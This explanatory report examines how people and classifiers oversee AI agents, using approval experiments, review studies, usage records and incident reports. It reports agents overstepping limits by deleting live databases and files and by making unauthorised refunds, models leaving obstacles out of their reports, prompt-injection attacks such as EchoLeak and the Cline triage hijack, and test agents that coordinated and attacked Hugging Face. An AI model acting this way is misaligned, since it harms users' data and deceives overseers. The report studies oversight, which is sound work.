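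The caution doesn't extend to money either. In the same office tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, far above its rate for leaks. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval cut this to 7.4%, and cut Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. A request to wipe a database looks alarming in almost any conversation, but refunds are part of a customer service agent's normal work, so an attacker can make a refund request look like any other. The shop therefore can't rely on the model's caution about irreversible actions to protect its payments.

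## Studies of people checking what agents do

If a shop can't rely on the model to be careful with money, it can ask an employee to check. The harness can hold a tool call until the employee allows or rejects it, or the employee can review the finished work and decide whether to accept it. Approval beforehand can stop an irreversible mistake, but the employee has to judge a single step, often without seeing what it is for. A reviewer sees the whole job, but possibly after the money is gone. The studies below all come from programming, where a colleague can usually reject a bad result before it does any damage.

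### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention, because most of what agents ask to do is harmless. Anthropic therefore measured attention in an experiment it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

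The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier that checks each action in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. An operator who adds a human check to an automatic one therefore can't assume that the two checks make independent errors.

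People also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The natural explanation is that people get used to clicking "approve", but the testers who clicked fastest may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even early in a session, people missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts would not make approval reliable.

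There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they probably read commands less carefully than they would have if a mistake could delete their own database. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also scored only dangerous commands, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

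Still, to match the classifier, people working on their own systems would have to be more than six times as likely to catch the command as they were in the study. If employees approving actions caught only 13.6% of failures, the smallest loss worth reviewing under the earlier rule would rise from $300 to about $1,100, assuming the same $3 review and 2% failure rate.

### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. The figure is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% deserved rejection.

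Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan is easier to judge than a command. It describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Users also see plans far less often than permission prompts, which may appear dozens or hundreds of times a day for one developer.

The contrast shows that people engage with plans, but not that they are good at finding dangers in them. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or forgot to mention a requirement. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users object, which Anthropic's experiment did not do. Approving a plan also gives little protection unless the harness holds the agent to the plan, and the harness did not do this in the attack tests on agents that planned first.

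Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Manual approval is therefore often weaker in practice than in the experiment, where the prompt appeared.

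### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of the classifier, from March 2026, made its decisions. Read-only actions went ahead without the classifier. So did edits to files inside the project, since a programmer can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to the classifier. Its prompt contained the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations, which might have made a bad action seem justified, and the tool results, which might have contained an attacker's instructions.

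The classifier worked in two passes. The first quickly gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a slower second pass reasoned about the same material and made the final decision. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The second pass reduced false alarms but made the classifier miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick pass missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous in this way, the second pass spares users about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and lets through roughly one more dangerous action.

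| Test of the full classifier | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of these figures but also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed. An independent test on ambiguous requests found a much higher miss rate.

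In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to a force-push, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history. The August experiment provides little evidence about such cases because its commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

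The shop could not use this design unchanged. Auto mode checks the user's messages for permission, which makes sense when the user is a programmer working on their own project. But the shop agent's users are customers, and a customer's request for $1,000 doesn't authorise anyone to pay it. A refund classifier would have to compare each refund with the shop's policy and the order record, and the shop would have to measure the classifier's miss rate from scratch.

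### Reviewers with twice the work

Reviewing finished work poses a different problem because agents produce more of it than people can read. In software companies, the unit of work is usually the pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it merges into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

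By the tenth month, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The load per reviewer had doubled, and the company handled the extra work mainly with automatic reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
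| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automatic review | about 19% | about 84% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, so people wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many, even though the share that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

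He and colleagues also compared pull requests written with AI to others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They went through no more rounds of revision but drew about 9% more human comments, which suggests that reviewers had more to discuss. These are only correlations, since developers may use AI for changes that are harder to review for reasons other than size.

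Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automatic reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may not have caught many faults before. There may also be faults that nobody has found yet, and a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

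The company is also an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. The gain in output from adopting AI was small and statistically uncertain in code from before 2022.

### More code but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Output grew much more at the start of the production process than at the end, as we would expect if checking limits how much of an agent's work is useful.

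Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How easily one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here for illustration, the output of one stage is

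output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where A is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. At that point, 10% more human effort raises output by almost 10%, so a team with plenty of AI-written code would gain far more from extra reviewing time than from another agent.

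The model doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues derived the elasticity from the shrinking gains, so it isn't separate evidence of why the gains shrink. A team may put more changes into each release without releasing more often. Some of the additional code may also be of little value. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. A study by He and colleagues provides more direct evidence of a bottleneck in review, but it covers only one company.

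### Work that only looks finished

Automatic tests can reduce reviewers' work because they can check any number of changes, but they don't check everything a reviewer would. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared project, judged agents' repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to criticism, so the result is stronger evidence about the tests than about what agents can do with feedback.

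Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is an attempt to turn the maintainers' judgement into a test. Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks based on their own projects, each spending over 40 hours per task. The criteria cover correct behaviour and other matters, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other changes are scored on a weighted list of criteria.

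Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These scores show that the best agents still fall well short of what maintainers ask for, but because they are weighted, they are not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Some criteria test whether the agent is thorough. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A reviewer who looks only at the lines the agent changed would miss a second bug that the agent left unfixed.

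Human review is an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, and Cognition's audits often found subtle problems in the originals. One automatic audit found a security hole in code that a project had already merged.

A reviewer short of time may read the agent's summary instead of its work, and the summary can leave out the most important fact. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this problem, although an omission doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive.

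Suppose the shop's agent can't open the returns policy, issues a refund anyway and reports "Refund completed". An employee who reads only that message has no reason to look further. But the harness records the failed attempt to open the file, and it can automatically attach every failed tool call to the agent's report, so the employee can see the failure even if the agent's message omits it.

### Which checks scale

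Anthropic compared human approval with a classifier on the same commands, but none of these studies compares either with plan approval, tests or sampling. To estimate how much human work each check would require, suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests a day and makes 20 tool calls for each.

| Check | Human work per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 20,000 decisions | Attention: testers missed 86% of clear dangers |
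| A classifier checks every action | About 80 false alarms, at a rate of 0.4%, plus any real dangers | Actions the customer or shop may or may not have authorised |
| A person approves each plan | 1,000 plans | Steps that depart from the plan, and an unknown catch rate |
| Software tests each result | None for routine results, but a lot of work to write the tests | Anything the tests leave out |
| A person examines a random sample | As many as the shop chooses | Mistakes outside the sample |

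Having a person approve every action scales worst, and the evidence against it is also the strongest. Approving whole plans instead cuts the number of decisions in this example by a factor of 20, to 1,000 a day, but that is still enough for people to start approving out of habit. Plan approval makes more sense for a few large or unusual jobs than for routine refunds.

Tests scale well when the shop can state the rule in advance. Software can check that a refund doesn't exceed the purchase price as easily on the thousandth request as on the first. It is much harder to write a test for whether the agent understood the complaint, and Cognition's 40 hours per task show how much work it takes to spell out good judgement. That work is worthwhile for a benchmark that many agents will take, or for a kind of request that comes up every day, but not for a request that comes up once.

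Sampling is the only human check here whose workload doesn't have to grow with the agent's. If an employee carefully examines 100 randomly chosen refunds and finds two wrong, the true error rate is probably between 0.2% and 7%, whether the shop paid 10,000 refunds that month or a million. That is precise enough to show that an agent has become much worse. But examining 100 refunds out of 10,000 finds only about 1% of the wrong ones, and only after the shop has paid them. Sampling therefore suits losses the shop can absorb, but it can't prevent a single ruinous payment.

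An estimate from a sample also depends on how many errors the employee catches. If the employee notices only half of the wrong refunds, finding two in a sample of 100 suggests an error rate of about 4%, not 2%. The shop can measure the share caught as Anthropic did, by putting a few false refunds into the queue and counting how many the employee finds. This also works for large refunds that still need approval beforehand, provided the harness blocks the false ones even if the employee approves them.

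## Usage records from deployed agents

Operators' records show how much power people give agents in ordinary work, outside of tests. Most of these records come from companies that sell agents, and they contain more information about permissions than about whether the agents' work was correct.

### How many actions can't be undone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest collection of usage records, covering 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The researchers had Claude, one of those models, read each call in context and classify it. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

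When the researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved in a call, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a user's words because the agent is moderating that user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer's employees may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

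The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, not of jobs. If an agent makes 20 calls per job, up to 16% of its jobs could include an irreversible action. The shop's agent might make 19 harmless lookups and then pay a refund on each job, so 5% of its calls would be irreversible but every job would include one. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as programming agents that repeatedly edit the same files. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and no other field for more than a few percentage points, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that handle refunds.

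Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for unattended trading. Anthropic couldn't tell whether such trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls, including attempts to steal passwords and keys, came from security tests. These records therefore can't be used to tell whether an agent was acting dangerously or being tested.

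People were less involved in more complex tasks. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, according to Claude's classification. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

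Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But no one interrupted 91% of turns, and we can't tell from the records whether anyone was watching them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting a programming agent can keep it from making a mistake worse, but an interruption would usually come too late to stop a refund.

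The figures also compare different people. They cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Manual approval was also the default setting at the time, and some people may have taken a while to change it.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

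Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The share of command-line users with their own rule for approving such commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Auto mode, now the default on several plans, ignores any approval rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, so a user with such a rule gives the agent less authority in auto mode than in manual mode. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that agents in auto mode work nine times as long between interruptions as they did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck of an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.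 In February, by contrast, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026, its researchers examined Claude Code sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. The agent did harm at least that severe without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

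This agrees with the tester experiment, in which people let most dangerous commands through, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, told Vorwerck that he switches from auto mode to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval prevents more of them.

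The percentages also depend on how many sessions the software flagged. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flags 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode looks slightly worse. The same is true whenever the software flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, and both figures exclude harm in sessions the software didn't flag.

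To find the causal effect, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random to users doing similar work, then search a random sample of all their sessions for harm. The shop could do this on a small scale by sending half of its low-value refunds to an employee and half to a classifier, then auditing both halves in the same way.

### How often automatic checks intervene

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar classifier called Auto-review, which is separate from the Codex feature of the same name. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It reviews only a small share of actions, because a sandbox or a list of approved commands already covers most of them. The published figures for automatic checks count different things:

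| Where | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic employees, March 2026 | 0.4% blocked | Ordinary tool calls |
| Cursor, Auto-review | About 4% blocked | Actions the classifier reviewed |
| Cursor, Auto-review | About 7% interrupted | Chats |
| Claude Code at Gusto, since mid-May 2026 | About 10% with a block | Sessions |
| Some of Cursor's large customers, previously | Roughly 40% blocked | Actions in the organisation |

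If Cursor's classifier reviews one action in ten, its 4% block rate amounts to 0.4% of all actions, the same as Anthropic's rate. The drop from 40% to 4% is smaller than it looks, because the 4% counts only the actions that the classifier reviewed.

When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a narrower or safer action without interrupting anyone. The classifier can also open files before deciding, since the safety of a command that runs a script may depend on what is in the script.

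These rates don't show whether the checks blocked the right actions. A classifier that blocks 4% of actions may be catching every dangerous one or missing most of them. Gomes and McPeak's team labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of Cursor developers' work to test their classifier, and added artificial cases of rare dangers. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of the dangerous actions it missed.

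The team found that the classifier could be inconsistent. It might allow the same action six times out of ten and block it the other four, usually because its instructions were too vague. If the classifier allows a dangerous action 60% of the time, an agent that tries it three times has a 94% chance of being allowed at least once. The team reran cases to find these inconsistencies and made the instructions more specific. An operator could also have the harness record each refusal and block retries.

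### What product teams allow

Programmers who use Claude Code or Cursor supervise an agent on their own work. Companies that build agents for other people seem to give those agents less freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial with users.

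Of the 60 respondents who gave a number of steps, 68% let their agent take at most 10 before a person intervened, and 47% allowed fewer than 5. Catching errors every 10 steps can keep them from compounding over a long run.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the main steps in advance. One team's system, for example, prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, and the agent has freedom only within each stage. Only one team let an agent explore without such a plan, and it did so only in a sandbox.

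Many teams limited their agents' authority as well as their autonomy. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. These limits protect against attackers as well as mistakes, which matters because 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams prioritized quality over security, and relied mostly on these limits for security.

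Among the 31 respondents who described how they checked output, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could put the true share using human review anywhere from about 57% to 86%. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human review. Some had experts review the cases that the judge rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find errors in the cases that the judge rated with high confidence.

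Reliability was the main obstacle. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Reliability is difficult partly because many teams learn of mistakes slowly. The insurance team discovers errors only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers.

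Delay and token costs worried these teams less. In the survey, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams said running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the agent saved. Running costs may matter more to a shop, because customer service employees are paid much less than doctors or senior engineers.

Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and interviewed only teams with working systems, so they advise against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The answers are also at least a year old. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The maximum that many product teams set was therefore an ordinary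 amount of work for a programming agent, though programmers can usually test and undo the result.

### Which work agents finish

In the Claude Code study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. When Claude made most of the planning decisions too, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about 8 when the user kept control of the details.

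People who understood the task got better results. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, the success rate was 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or higher expertise. But the same type of model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Passing tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, as the programming experiments showed.

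OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) includes records of harder work by the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

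Under Ord's constant-hazard model, a rate of 46% should fall to about 21% in the longer group. The actual 35% is consistent with a hazard that falls during a task, or with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. It may also reflect selection, since researchers may delegate a long task only when it looks suitable. OpenAI cautions that changes in delegation could also explain some of the rise since March.

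Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An overall average would be a poor guide to which of these jobs to leave to an agent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% result as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% includes tasks that an agent completed with help.

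OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the series, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, this exclusion makes the success rates too high.

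Spending grew faster than success, with the median researcher's daily use of agents rising from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, daily use reached $23,000 in October, about twice the September figure. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes the growth to several possible causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. The dollar figures are based on list prices, so they don't show what the computing cost OpenAI. Calculating a cost per completed task would also require the number of tasks and the value of the researchers' time. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents, which suggests that researchers value them highly, though the choice was hypothetical.

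## Incident reports

Incident reports explain individual failures, which usage records seldom do even though they cover huge numbers of actions. Good ones identify the permission or missing backup that turned a mistake into a loss. Most come from the victim or the company whose product failed, so the blame and the size of the damage are often disputed.

### Agents that deleted the wrong thing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it had write access to the live database and wiped it, deleting records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised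 and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would have limited the damage to test data.

The best-documented case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task on April 24 in the company's staging environment, where it tests changes before they go live. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

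The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, Railway's tokens could not be given narrower permissions, so this one could also delete live data. Railway's software did not require confirmation, and a single nine-second request deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

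The next morning, a Saturday, the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, published by ABC News, that Railway restored the data on Sunday from offsite disaster backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

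A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, as would a delay before it became final. Railway already had such a delay on its newer routes, but the agent's request went through an older route without one. Railway has since added the delay there too.

An instruction in the prompt did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had broken every principle it was given. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model composes such explanations afterwards from the same history it uses to answer any other question. The quoted rule also refers specifically to Git, a tool that keeps the history of a project's files, and not to databases. Crane argues more convincingly that prompts are only advisory and that the systems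 a model acts on have to enforce the limits.

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analysed historical stock-options data, and one step was to rebuild a testing environment. The environment contained junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in a second place. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted its files. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable, and the developer had no remote backup. A sandbox without write access to the live files would have limited the damage to the testing environment.

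All of this rests on the account of one developer, who has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a similar case from November, Claude erased a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. Baude recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files where the agent couldn't reach them.

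The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a permanent loss of data in July 2026 at the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, which photographs ancient inscriptions and temples. The project's director had asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. A mistake in the agent's command left the folder name blank, so the command began deleting everything on the computer, including the connected Windows drives. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites. It then spent about $18,000 on better backups.

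The agent detected the problem and tried to stop the deletion, but an automatic safety check blocked it twice. The deletion ran for about four minutes, until the director shut the system down by hand. The account comes from a personal blog that relies mainly on the director's report, so the details are less certain than those of the PocketOS incident. If they are right, they show that a check meant to block dangerous actions can also block the action that would end an accident, a problem that tests of blocking rates don't measure. An emergency stop therefore shouldn't have to pass the check.

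*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes an earlier case in which human approval failed to prevent data loss. Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree (a separate working copy of a project). Then, without checking what it meant, he approved the agent's suggestion to clean up the worktrees. Within 30 seconds, the agent had deleted all 29 of his active worktrees and the unsaved work in them. Testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but those commands could do no harm, whereas Gaubert's own work was at stake.

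A company that investigates several failures together can find a pattern that no single victim could see. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Most came from users who had given the agent full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. Sandboxes plausibly prevent this kind of accident, but estimating how much they reduce the risk would also require OpenAI's figures on how many people use each mode.

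### Attacks through text that agents read

An agent with too much authority can cause an accident on its own, but an attack also requires someone to write text that misleads the agent. Public reports often don't clearly distinguish researchers' demonstrations of such attacks from actual thefts.

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that it had fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak private data by including it in the web address of an image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

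The developers of Cline, an open-source programming agent, used a second agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could hijack the sorting agent and ultimately expose the credentials that the developers used to publish new versions. In February 2026, eight days after Khan published the finding, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their permission. It was downloaded about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it around eight hours later.

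OpenClaw is not malicious, but an intruder who can publish a program can put almost anything on its users' machines, so the damage could have been much worse. The sorting agent only needed to read and label reports. If its developers had not let it run commands or access the systems that publish releases, hidden text could at worst have made it mislabel a report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

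In July 2026, agents carried out attacks while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others an unreleased model, and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. From July 8, about 1,200 of the agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the afternoon of July 11, the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the board's traffic. The attack wound down on July 12,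 after many of the agents' runs ended.

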